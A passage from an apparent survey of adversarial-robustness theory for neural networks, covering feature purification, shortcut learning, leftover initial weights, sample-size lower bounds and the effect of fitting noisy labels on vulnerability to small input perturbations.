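The label depends on the few large coefficients that produced the input, so this direction can be called spurious even though the position along it is the sum that defines the label. A perturbation of 0.006 changes each coefficient by 0.000006, far less than the noise already does, and leaves the features that are present intact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore count the original label as still correct.

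Their main theorem, stated for k = d^0.36, assumes enough training examples (polynomially many in d) and slightly more neurons than features. Ordinary training then produces a network whose standard error tends to 0 as d grows, but whose robust error tends to 1 for any ℓ2 perturbation budget of at least 1/k^(0.5+10c), where c is a small constant. This holds even with unlimited training data, weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at each step) and extremely long training, so overfitting isn't the cause. The same perturbation fools every network trained on such data, whatever its random starting weights, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

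Adversarial training removes the mixture. Perturbed inputs contain far more of the dense direction than ordinary inputs do, with a sign opposite to the label, so training on them reduces the mixture's weight and hardly changes the neuron's own feature. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network and uses the fast gradient method, the robust error tends to 0 for all ℓ2 perturbations up to 1/k^(0.5+c), not just the ones used in training. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their squared length. They call this process feature purification, in which training cleans up the network's existing features rather than discarding them or adding new robust ones.

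The two budgets in these theorems differ by a factor of k^(9c), which grows without limit as k increases, but if c is small it may be close to 1 for any realistic k. The proof also fixes the output weights and raises the biases on a preset schedule instead of learning them. The theorems therefore show that the mechanism exists in an idealised network, but don't estimate its size in a real one.

The robust solution needs biases or something like them. Allen-Zhu and Li show that constant-degree polynomials, including linear classifiers, have a robust error of at least nearly one half, even on noiseless data and against a much weaker ℓ∞ attacker. The same is true of a linearised version of the network, whose features stay at their random starting values. None of these models can set small coefficients to zero while passing on large ones.

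### Purification in image networks

In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li compared adversarially training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 from random weights and from ordinarily trained weights. If ordinary training already finds most of each robust feature, starting from its weights should work at least as well as starting from random weights.

| Attack budget | Robust accuracy (standard accuracy) from random weights | Robust accuracy (standard accuracy) from ordinarily trained weights |
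|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| ℓ2, 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

It did no harm, but this is weak evidence for purification, because a network could also recover from a bad start. Adversarial training has improved since then. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy about 16 percentage points higher at 8/255.

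In a more direct test of single layers, Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a network, froze the layers below a chosen one, and gave that layer and all later ones new random weights. They then trained the reset layers, first normally and then adversarially. If the purification principle holds, most neurons should have similar weights before and after this final adversarial training, with a cosine of perhaps 0.8 or more. The cosine between a neuron's weights and its random starting weights, or between the weights of two different neurons, should be small, perhaps below 0.2. They report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 fit this pattern.

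The procedure favoured that result to some extent, because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the last stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network. With longer training, individual neurons could change much more and even swap places. Robust accuracy was 0% after the ordinary training stage, regardless of when they stopped the last stage, even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network. Robust features in the early layers therefore do not protect a network if ordinary training shapes the later ones.

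They also tried to rebuild images as sums of the features in a network's first layer. With an adversarially trained AlexNet, this took about 4% of the features on average, while ordinarily trained features required more. Rebuilding perturbations from robust features took denser combinations when the perturbations were made against ordinary networks than when they were made against robust ones. The theory predicts both results, but they do not show that the density arose as the theory describes.

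### Which features training learns first

All the features in the sparse-coding model are equally robust. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead used data with both robust and non-robust features, in roughly the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Each input consists of many patches, like the small regions of a photograph. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as a trace of fur texture barely distinguishable from noise. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is about as large as a weak feature, so the attacker can replace the weak features with those of another class but can only slightly reduce a strong one.

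A network can bring the training loss close to zero using only the strong features or only the weak ones. It is robust on almost all inputs if it uses the strong features, but an attacker can fool it on almost all inputs if it uses the weak ones. Li and Li proved that ordinary gradient descent produces a network that relies on the weak features.

The network applies the same filters to every patch and uses a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. If a filter has weight A on a strong feature with strength α, each step increases A in proportion to A² times the sum of α³ over the patches that contain the feature. The weight B on a weak feature with strength β grows in the same way with the sum of β³. Growth accelerates as the weights get larger, so the weight on the feature with the larger sum becomes much larger than the other.

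In Li and Li's simulation, one patch had a strong feature with strength 2 and fifteen had a weak feature with strength 1, so the sums were 8 and 15. If both weights start at the same small value and follow this rule, the strong feature's weight has only about doubled when the weak feature's weight starts growing rapidly. The network then fits the examples, the gradients shrink, and the strong feature's weight never catches up.

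The result depends on there being enough weak features. Because strength is cubed, a feature ten times as strong as the weak ones is outweighed only if there are more than a thousand times as many weak patches. Li and Li assume that the weak features have the larger sum, so their theorem doesn't cover images in which they don't.

Under the theorem for ordinary training, the network fits its training set and has a standard error close to 0 when the dimension is sufficiently high. It can also classify inputs that lack the strong features. A perturbation that replaces the weak features with those of another class, chosen at random, makes the network misclassify nearly every input. Constructing this perturbation doesn't require access to the network, so it too should transfer between networks. For adversarial training from random weights, Li and Li prove that the network learns the strong features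 and has a robust error close to 0.

In this analysis, adversarial training has two phases. At first the weights are small, and so is the gradient used to perturb the inputs. Training therefore proceeds much as it would without an attacker, and the network learns weak features. Once the weights on those features are large enough, the perturbations erase the features from the training inputs, and the weights stop growing. The strong features survive the perturbations, so their weights keep growing and eventually dominate.

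In the simulation, the change came around epoch 150 of 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Before that, standard accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero. Afterwards, the weights on weak features levelled off, and both the weights on strong features and robust accuracy began to rise. Li and Li call this a phase transition, but they do not show that the rise becomes a jump in any limit. The transition occurs as training time increases, with the attacker's budget held fixed.

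The delay also depends on the attack, which takes a single gradient step that gets shorter as the gradient gets smaller. An attack that used the whole perturbation budget from the start would presumably suppress the weak features sooner.

Li and Li looked for the same order of learning in photographs. Much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, they made a non-robust set of images from the features of an ordinary network and a robust set from those of an adversarially trained one. They tracked accuracy on both sets during training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ordinary training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust set, while adversarial training limited accuracy on that set and raised it on the robust set. The later experiments by Crawford and colleagues suggest that images made from robust features still contain fragile patterns, which makes this measure less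 clear-cut.

In Li and Li's model, adversarial training shifts the network's reliance from one set of features to another, which requires large changes in the weights. In the sparse-coding model, it purifies features instead, so each neuron keeps its feature and loses a small addition to it. The layer-by-layer comparison of 2020 fits purification better, but because training was stopped early, it can't rule out larger shifts with longer training. Both processes could also happen in the same network.

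### The same race with a shortcut

A network can also learn a true rule and a pattern that merely correlates with the label at different speeds. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) studies inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they agree (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). The third coordinate equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples. A two-layer ReLU network learns from these examples by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network using one batch at a time, and each batch is freshly drawn.

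The third coordinate predicts the label by itself, so the network can start using it immediately. Neither of the first two coordinates predicts the label alone, and the weights for the XOR rule start with a disadvantage of about √d. Once the network has learned this shortcut, it fits most of the examples, and their gradients become exponentially small. Little gradient then remains for learning the XOR rule.

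LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ falls faster than 1/log d, a network trained for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut still relies entirely on the shortcut. Its accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 where it doesn't.

If the fraction of exceptions, λ, stays constant, the exceptions keep producing large gradients, and the true rule can catch up with the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, which ignores how the growing signal affects the fit, the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so the true rule takes roughly four times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut.

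This theorem concerns misleading correlations. It does not explain imperceptible attacks, because reversing the third coordinate changes it by 2, and the same change to the first coordinate would reverse the true label. It is relevant here because it shows that ordinary training can neglect a feature for the same reason as in Li and Li's model, which is that a faster-growing feature has already removed most of the loss.

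### Starting weights that training never corrects

In the models above, the spurious component comes from the training inputs, but it can also come from a neuron's starting weights. Suppose all the data lie in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space, so that every input is zero along the remaining ℓ directions. Each gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to the neuron's weights, so the weights' components along those ℓ directions keep their random starting values however long training continues.

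Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences. The network has m hidden neurons, and its output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The other weights start as Gaussian noise with variance 1/d, a standard choice. At an input that activates a share p of the neurons, the gradient along the empty directions is, with high probability, at least

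√(pℓ/(2d)).

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are empty, this guarantees a gradient of at least about 0.35, with a typical value nearer 0.5. A perturbation of about 10 should reverse a network output of 5, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. By comparison, an input with 3,072 coordinates of size 1 has a length of about 55. The perturbation is at right angles to all possible data, so it brings the input no closer to the other class.

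This gives one reason why a network would have weight on the corner pixels of MNIST, where ordinary test images can't reveal it.

A large gradient does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues proved that separately. They found a single direction that works for every input in the subspace, with only the length of the perturbation varying. The length is at most a constant times

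(output of the network) × (m / number of helpful neurons) × √(d/ℓ),

where the helpful neurons are the active ones whose sign is opposite to the prediction. The direction combines all the neurons, not just the active ones. It raises the values of the helpful neurons without raising those that support the prediction.

The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their method of proof, and the gradient bound doesn't require it. They also argue that training practically stops once the outputs reach about ln²d, so in high dimensions the perturbation is much shorter than the input. But for d = 3,072, ln²d is about 64, which exceeds the length of the input, so the perturbation is much shorter only if the outputs stay well below ln²d.

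Starting training with smaller random weights reduces the leftover weights. If the variance is about 1/d² instead of 1/d, the gradient along the empty directions is at most about 1/√d, and an attacker would need a perturbation roughly as long as the input. ℓ2 regularisation also reduces the leftover weights, by multiplying all weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. Along the empty directions nothing offsets this shrinkage, so the leftover weights decay exponentially. But the decay can be slow. With a factor of 0.99999, they still have 37% of their original size after 100,000 steps.

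Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the network more robust to perturbations outside the data subspace and to unrestricted ones. Perturbations within the subspace worked almost as well as before, as expected if they arise from the weights that training changes.

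Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The variance along the remaining directions is small but not zero, so gradient descent slowly adjusts the weights along them. Some of these directions may also carry information about the class, in which case ordinary training can increase their weights, as the Gaussian analysis of Ilyas and colleagues showed.

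Attacks that exploit leftover weights should also transfer less often than attacks on the other spurious components. Two networks with different random starting weights have unrelated leftovers, so a perturbation designed to exploit those of one network should have little effect on the other. A dense mixture or a sum of cluster centres, however, is much the same in every network trained on similar data. Attacks on CIFAR-10 networks often transfer, so leftover weights can't be their main cause. Leftover weights are a more plausible source of the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which rarely transfer.

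## Noise memorised from a finite sample

A learner trained on finitely many examples cannot average away all of their noise, and the remainder becomes part of the learned weights. This spurious, memorised component can make a classifier vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns and the learner only takes an average.

### Averaging labelled examples

Take again the learner that multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights, now with n examples from the two-direction model. The average keeps the full signal, s·u, and reduces the noise in each of the d coordinates from σ to σ/√n. The remaining noise has a length of about σ√(d/n). If d is large, almost all of it lies at right angles to u. The spurious-to-signal ratio is therefore about

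σ√(d/n)/s.

An attacker who leaves the signal alone fools the classifier on half of all inputs when this ratio equals s/ε. Solving for n gives

n = d·ε²σ²/s⁴.

With fewer examples than this, more than half of inputs are vulnerable. Doubling s halves the ratio and doubles the threshold, so the learner needs one sixteenth as many examples.

The formula and the following numbers are an illustrative calculation, not a published result. They use d = 100,000, s = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 5.

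| Training examples | Spurious-to-signal ratio | Standard error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 106 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 250 | 2 | below 0.001% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | below 0.001% | 0.02% |

About 106 examples bring the standard error down to 0.1%, but an attacker can still fool the classifier on 95% of inputs. Reducing that share to 50% takes 250 examples, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 850.

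All these numbers grow in proportion to d, so for a fixed ε, robustness needs the same multiple of the data whatever the dimension. The multiple grows with d if the attacker's ℓ2 reach also grows. An ℓ∞ attacker's reach does, because moving every coordinate by ε makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d.

### A lower bound for every learning algorithm

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a sample-size theorem for this second case. Their data are also two round Gaussian clouds, but their attacker is ℓ∞. The calculation above held both s and σ fixed, whereas their class mean has length √d, or about 1 per coordinate, and their σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

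With this scaling, one example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. Averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%, if ε is between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼. Substituting s = √d, σ = c·d^(1/4) and an ℓ2 reach of ε√d into the formula from the two-direction model gives n = c²ε²√d, which is the same order. The attacker here can also move along the signal, unlike the one in that formula, but a budget of ¼ can reduce the signal by at most a quarter.

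Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. If the class mean is random and the learner has at most about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than guessing.

The proof starts with the best estimate of the class mean given the n training examples. This estimate is a vector z, equal to the examples' average multiplied by n/(n + σ²). The attacker subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. Given only the training data, inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on that data can separate them. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of z exceeds ε in size. When n is far below σ², the multiplier shrinks the average so much that every coordinate of z is small, even though together the coordinates carry enough evidence to classify ordinary inputs.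 The same z works against every algorithm trained on those examples, so the attack transfers between algorithms.

The theorem describes growth in very high dimensions and is of little use for datasets of ordinary size. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a single example makes the largest coordinate of z about 0.5, even when σ² is as large as √d. That exceeds a budget of ¼, so the lower bound is close to zero. In 100 million dimensions with σ² = 10,000, the theorem guarantees a robust error near 50% only up to about 15 examples.

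The extra data requirement also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). Training on one example again gives a standard error of at most 1%. A linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples to be robust, and no linear classifier is robust for ε above 3τ. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. The rounding removes small changes before they can add up, as the biases do in Allen-Zhu and Li's network.

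MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training examples they needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

In the 2018 experiments, an adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The CIFAR-10 gap has since narrowed but was still about 26 percentage points in the 2026 measurements by Crawford and colleagues.

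The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one measuring ordinary accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions stay the same under perturbation. The second part doesn't depend on labels, so a learner can reduce it using unlabelled inputs. An adversarial training method based on this idea improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

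However, more data does not always narrow the gap in standard error between adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studied Gaussian and binary data with ℓ∞ attacks and proved that additional examples can widen this gap before eventually narrowing it.

### Accurate on new points, wrong on the training points

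Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe a predictor that carries a lot of memorised noise but fits its training data very badly. Memorised noise is usually associated with models that fit their training data too well.

Their task is regression, so the model predicts a number. Each input has one signal coordinate and d nuisance coordinates. On new inputs, the signal coordinate has variance γ > 1 and each nuisance coordinate has variance 1. The label is the signal coordinate divided by √γ, with no added noise.

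The n training inputs are an idealised version of such data. Each has a signal coordinate of √γ, a label of 1 and a nuisance part of length √d. The nuisance parts are mutually orthogonal, as independent noise vectors in high dimensions nearly are.

The learner outputs a weighted sum of the training inputs, as gradient descent on a linear model does when it starts from zero. Equal weights turn out to be best. Let r be the factor by which the predictor scales the true label, so that r = 1 is correct. To reach a given r, the learner has to add up r/(γn) of every training input, and that brings along noise of length

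r√d/(γ√n).

The weight on the signal is r/√γ, so the spurious-to-signal ratio is √(d/(γn)). This is the ratio for the average in the two-direction model with s = √γ and σ = 1.

On a new input, the memorised noise is unrelated to the input's own nuisance part, so it adds only r²d/(γ²n) to the mean squared error. But a training input contains one of the noise vectors that went into the predictor. The two line up, and the prediction becomes

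r·(1 + d/(γn)),

although the label is 1. The error on new points is therefore small once n is well above d/γ², whereas a correctly scaled predictor fits its training points only once n is well above d/γ. Between these two values, every weighted sum with a small error on new points has a large error on its training points. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting.

Their measure of adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in output that an attacker can cause without touching the signal coordinate. If the root-mean-square change per coordinate is at most δ, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most δ√d, and the sensitivity is

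δ·r·d/(γ√n).

The table applies their formulas to γ = 100, d = 50,000 and δ = 0.1. "Best predictor" means the weighted sum with the lowest error on new points, and "exact fit" means the shortest weight vector that fits every training label. A model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1 on both new and training points.

| Training examples | Best predictor: error on new points | Best predictor: error on training points | Best predictor: sensitivity | Exact fit: error on new points | Exact fit: sensitivity |
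|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2,450 | 11.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 22 | 4.8 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

With 100 examples, the best predictor is accurate on new points but predicts about 5.7 for every training point. Changing each coordinate by 0.1, a tenth of the noise already there, can shift the predictor's output by 4.8, nearly five standard deviations of the label.

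Keeping the sensitivity below a tolerance τ requires

n ≥ δ²r²d²/(γ²τ²).

In the example, this is about 2,500 for a tolerance of 1. When r = τ = 1, the formula is the same as n = d·ε²σ²/s⁴, with ε = δ√d. Robustness therefore takes roughly δ²d/τ² times as many examples as accuracy on new points. Robustness need not come after exact fitting becomes accurate, since the order depends on the size of the perturbation and the tolerance. The curves are smooth for any fixed d and γ, so these sample sizes, which Ranade and Sahai describe as phases, are gradual crossovers.

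The exact fit's sensitivity, by contrast, first rises as n grows, peaks at n = d/γ (500 in the example), and then falls. With few examples, the exact fit matches the labels mostly through the training points' noise and puts little weight on the signal. With 100 examples, r is one sixth, so the output hardly responds to any change in the input. More examples increase r, which at first increases the memorised noise as well, but the sensitivity divided by r falls throughout.

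In this model, the exact fit and the best predictor are multiples of the same weight vector. If only the sign of the output mattered, as in classification, they would be equally vulnerable. Fitting the labels exactly makes the regression inaccurate, but it doesn't cause the spurious weight.

An attacker can also use any training point to find a direction that works. Adding δ times the point's nuisance part to a new input changes the output by δ·r·d/(γn) without changing the label. This change is about 0.48 in the example with 100 training points. The strongest attack adds the nuisance parts of all the training points, scaled down to fit the budget. Because these parts are at right angles, their combined effect is √n times that of a single one, which gives the 4.8 in the table. The misfit on a training point and the sensitivity along its nuisance part come from the same term, d/(γn), so someone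 who could see the model's training errors could work out how vulnerable it is. The large errors could also reveal which inputs were in the training set.

Ordinary training can produce such a predictor. Ranade and Sahai analysed stochastic gradient descent with a large constant learning rate and a single pass over the training examples. In their example with 100 training points, the error on new points falls to about 0.07 while the training error rises to about 24. Further passes at that rate make both errors much larger.

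The result applies to linear predictors. If the signal direction is unknown, adding a component outside the span of the training inputs can't help on average. Ranade and Sahai also give a nonlinear scheme that avoids the large training error. In a companion paper, they report that the main effects persist when training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution.

### When labels are noisy and the fit is exact

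Fitting the training labels exactly, known as interpolation, adds a separate problem when those labels contain noise. The averaging calculation and the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues do not assume interpolation.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied labels that equal a smooth function of the input plus random noise. The inputs spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional cube, and the fitted function must pass within a tolerance t of every training label. Without an attacker, even requiring an exact fit (t = 0) does not slow the rate at which the best achievable error falls as the number of training points n grows. The function can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and jump to the noisy label in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point, where new inputs almost never land.

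An attacker can move an input into one of those neighbourhoods. Peng and Yang proved that this adds an error of the order of the average, over inputs, of

the largest (|label noise| − t)² among the training points within reach,

counting only noise larger than t. The bound applies to every method that fits this closely, including neural networks of any architecture.

For a budget ε, the expected number of training points within reach is of order n·ε^d. If the tolerance is at most a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the added error is proportional to n·ε^d while n·ε^d is small. Once n·ε^d is around 1, the error no longer tends to zero. When n·ε^d exceeds a large enough multiple of log n, the error grows like log(n·ε^d). More data then makes even the best exact fit worse, because more noisy points come within reach, whereas averaging improves with more data.

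A looser fit avoids the problem. The largest noise value among n examples is roughly √log n in size. If t is at least a suitable multiple of √log n, the best achievable error under attack has the same order as without any fitting requirement.

In simulations with one input dimension, Peng and Yang estimated a cubic curve from 80 points between −2 and 2, with a noise standard deviation of 0.71. An ordinary smooth estimate had a median squared error of 0.07 without an attack and 0.16 when the attacker could move inputs by 0.05. Forcing the same estimate to within 0.3 of every label left the error without an attack unchanged but raised the error under attack to 0.49. With a tolerance of about 0.9, the error under attack was 0.20.

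This mechanism is a poor explanation for imperceptible changes to images. If 50,000 training images were spread evenly over a cube with 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ∞ attacker would have to be able to change each pixel by up to about 94% of its range to expect one training image within reach of a new image. The mechanism could matter more if the images varied along far fewer dimensions and the attacker could change them along those dimensions.

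### Exact fits to noiseless labels

An exact fit can be fragile even without label noise. The minimum-norm fit of Narang and colleagues is one example, but the constant function +1 fits the same labels exactly and has no adversarial examples. The fragility therefore depends on which exact fit the learner chooses.

The concentration of adversarial examples near training points is also specific to that set-up. In a linear model such as Ranade and Sahai's, the gradient is the same everywhere, so new inputs are as sensitive as training inputs. Narang and colleagues also tried features that were random sums of sines and cosines. With fewer features than frequencies but more features than training points, adversarial examples remained common and were spread over the whole input range.

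Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, asked whether fitting the training data less exactly improves robustness when the labels have no noise. They first studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared length of the weights, and approaches the minimum-norm exact fit as λ goes to 0.

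Let P be the error in the learned weight along the true direction and O the length of the spurious part at right angles to it. If an ℓ2 attacker has to leave the true label unchanged, the mean squared error under attack is

P² + (1 + ε²)·O² + ε·√(8/π)·O·√(P² + O²).

Without an attacker, the error is P² + O², and the exact fit is best. An attack makes O count for more than P. Raising the penalty λ from zero reduces O faster than it increases P, so some positive λ gives the lowest error under attack.

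The improvement from ridge regression can be small. With twice as many dimensions as examples and ε = 0.4, their formulas give the exact fit signal and spurious weights of 0.5 each. Its error under attack is 0.766, compared with 0.746 for the best ridge penalty. This gain comes from smaller outputs, since ridge regression slightly increases the spurious-to-signal ratio, from 1 to about 1.02. Multiplying the exact fit by 0.75 leaves the ratio at 1 and lowers the error to 0.728, but smaller outputs would not help a classifier that uses only the sign.

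Donhauser and colleagues' classification result is stronger evidence against exact fitting because avoiding it improves the direction of the weights. They adversarially trained a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks on data whose true label depends on only one coordinate, using 1,000 examples, eight times as many dimensions and an attack budget of 0.1. Once the classifier got every training example right under attack, reducing the ridge penalty much further raised both its standard and robust error. Stopping gradient descent early avoided much of this increase.

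As the penalty goes to zero, training maximises the smallest margin on any attacked training example. In high dimensions, the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so raising every margin requires putting weight on many coordinates unrelated to the label. An ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of these coordinates at once. With a larger penalty, training favours a high average margin instead, which a classifier can achieve with fewer coordinates. This explanation is a conjecture supported by simulations.

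Some of the training perturbations moved inputs across the true boundary, in effect mislabelling about 8% of them. To rule this out as the cause, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations that kept the true label, and a small penalty still did harm. They also derived exact limits for both errors as the number of examples and the dimension d grow in proportion and the budget shrinks like 1/√d. They computed these limits by solving an optimisation problem numerically, and the results agreed with the simulations.

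They found a similar effect in shallow neural networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s, with ambiguous images removed from the data. Networks whose training stopped early had higher robust accuracy than networks trained to convergence.

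## Training on structured data and on random data

Suppose two networks train on the same photographs, one with correct labels and the other with random labels. The first can learn a rule that works on new photographs, while the second can only memorise each photograph's label. Any vulnerability the second network develops therefore cannot come from patterns that predict the label.

The theories covered so far predict different results for the second network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training picks up fragile patterns because they predict the label, so this source of vulnerability should vanish when the labels are random. The dense mixture described by Allen-Zhu and Li should mostly vanish too, because it depends on a correlation with the label, which random labels remove except for chance correlations in the sample. The leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues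 studied should remain whatever the labels are, because they lie in directions the inputs never occupy.

A model that memorises random labels should be more vulnerable to adversarial examples than one trained on correct labels. In the two-direction model, a learner that averages label times input has a spurious-to-signal ratio of σ√(d/n)/s when the labels are correct, which shrinks as the number of examples n grows. When the labels are random, the signal in the average shrinks like 1/√n, just as the noise does, so the ratio stays near σ√d/s for any n. For d = 100,000, s = 10 and σ = 1, this is about 32, compared with 1 for a thousand correctly labelled examples.

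If only a share η of the labels is wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2η and the noise stays the same. With 10% wrong labels, the averaging learner needs about 390 examples to reach a ratio of 2, up from 250. Averaging is therefore robust to wrong labels, which do more harm to a learner that must fit every label exactly.

When all labels are random, new inputs also have no true label, so robust accuracy is undefined for them. Most experiments therefore randomise only some of the training labels and test on correctly labelled data.

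### Wrong labels in the training set

Deep networks can fit many wrong training labels and still have high standard accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether such networks also stay accurate under adversarial attack. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and added Gaussian noise to them to make 4,000 training images. They then flipped a share of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 64/255.

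With little pixel noise, the training images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not give them different labels. Its training error stayed high, but its standard and adversarial errors on test images were low. With more pixel noise, the network could distinguish the images and fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Standard error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adversarial error rose faster. At a pixel noise variance of 1, standard error stayed close to zero over a range of label noise while adversarial error rose steeply.

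The low-noise case is a useful control because its labels were just as wrong. The damage came when the network fitted the wrong labels. The timing supports this. After 20 training steps, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had fitted both. In the network's last hidden layer, attacked 0s that it classified as 1 lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1. Results were similar for Nakkiran's black and white images.

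Sanyal and colleagues also gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set and trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs. Adversarial error again jumped as the share of random labels grew, while standard error rose much more slowly.

One theorem covers every classifier that fits its training data perfectly, whatever its architecture. Suppose that most inputs fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single true class and a non-negligible share of the data. With enough training examples, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier reproduces the wrong label. For 100 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 training examples make every input vulnerable with 95% probability.

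Photographs are rarely packed this tightly, so we can conclude little from the theorem about imperceptible changes to them. Sanyal and colleagues note that classifiers in practice are much more vulnerable than they would be from memorising label noise alone.

The choice of model can also prevent memorisation. In a one-dimensional construction, Sanyal and colleagues make the true label depend on certain binary digits of the integer nearest to the input. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit the flipped labels, so it learns the true rule, which is robust. A learner that can use arbitrary intervals fits every label and may still have zero standard error, but its adversarial error is at least 10% however small the perturbation budget.

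Later theoretical work also finds that fitting noise increases adversarial vulnerability. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) gives a lower bound on adversarial error for all classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly, and shows that uniformly random label errors are nearly as harmful as errors chosen by an adversary. In its experiments, natural label errors did less harm than uniformly random ones, so experiments with random flips may exaggerate the harm from ordinary annotation mistakes. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that overfitting noise can make adversarial error grow very large even when the true model is robust.

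Adversarially trained networks fit fewer wrong labels than ordinarily trained ones, though the reduction can be modest. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set, or 9,000 images. An ordinarily trained network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. If the random labels were drawn uniformly, about 8,100 of them would be wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven eighths of the wrong labels.

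### Correct labels that a network cannot learn

Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also fail to fit some correctly labelled training images, such as a picture of an unusual kind of cat. A network that can't connect such a picture to the rest of its class has to memorise it, much as it would a mislabelled one. Memorising it helps the network classify similar pictures in the test set, so failing to do so may explain part of the drop in standard accuracy caused by adversarial training.

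Such images are central to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026). In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher network. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. The usual symptom is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

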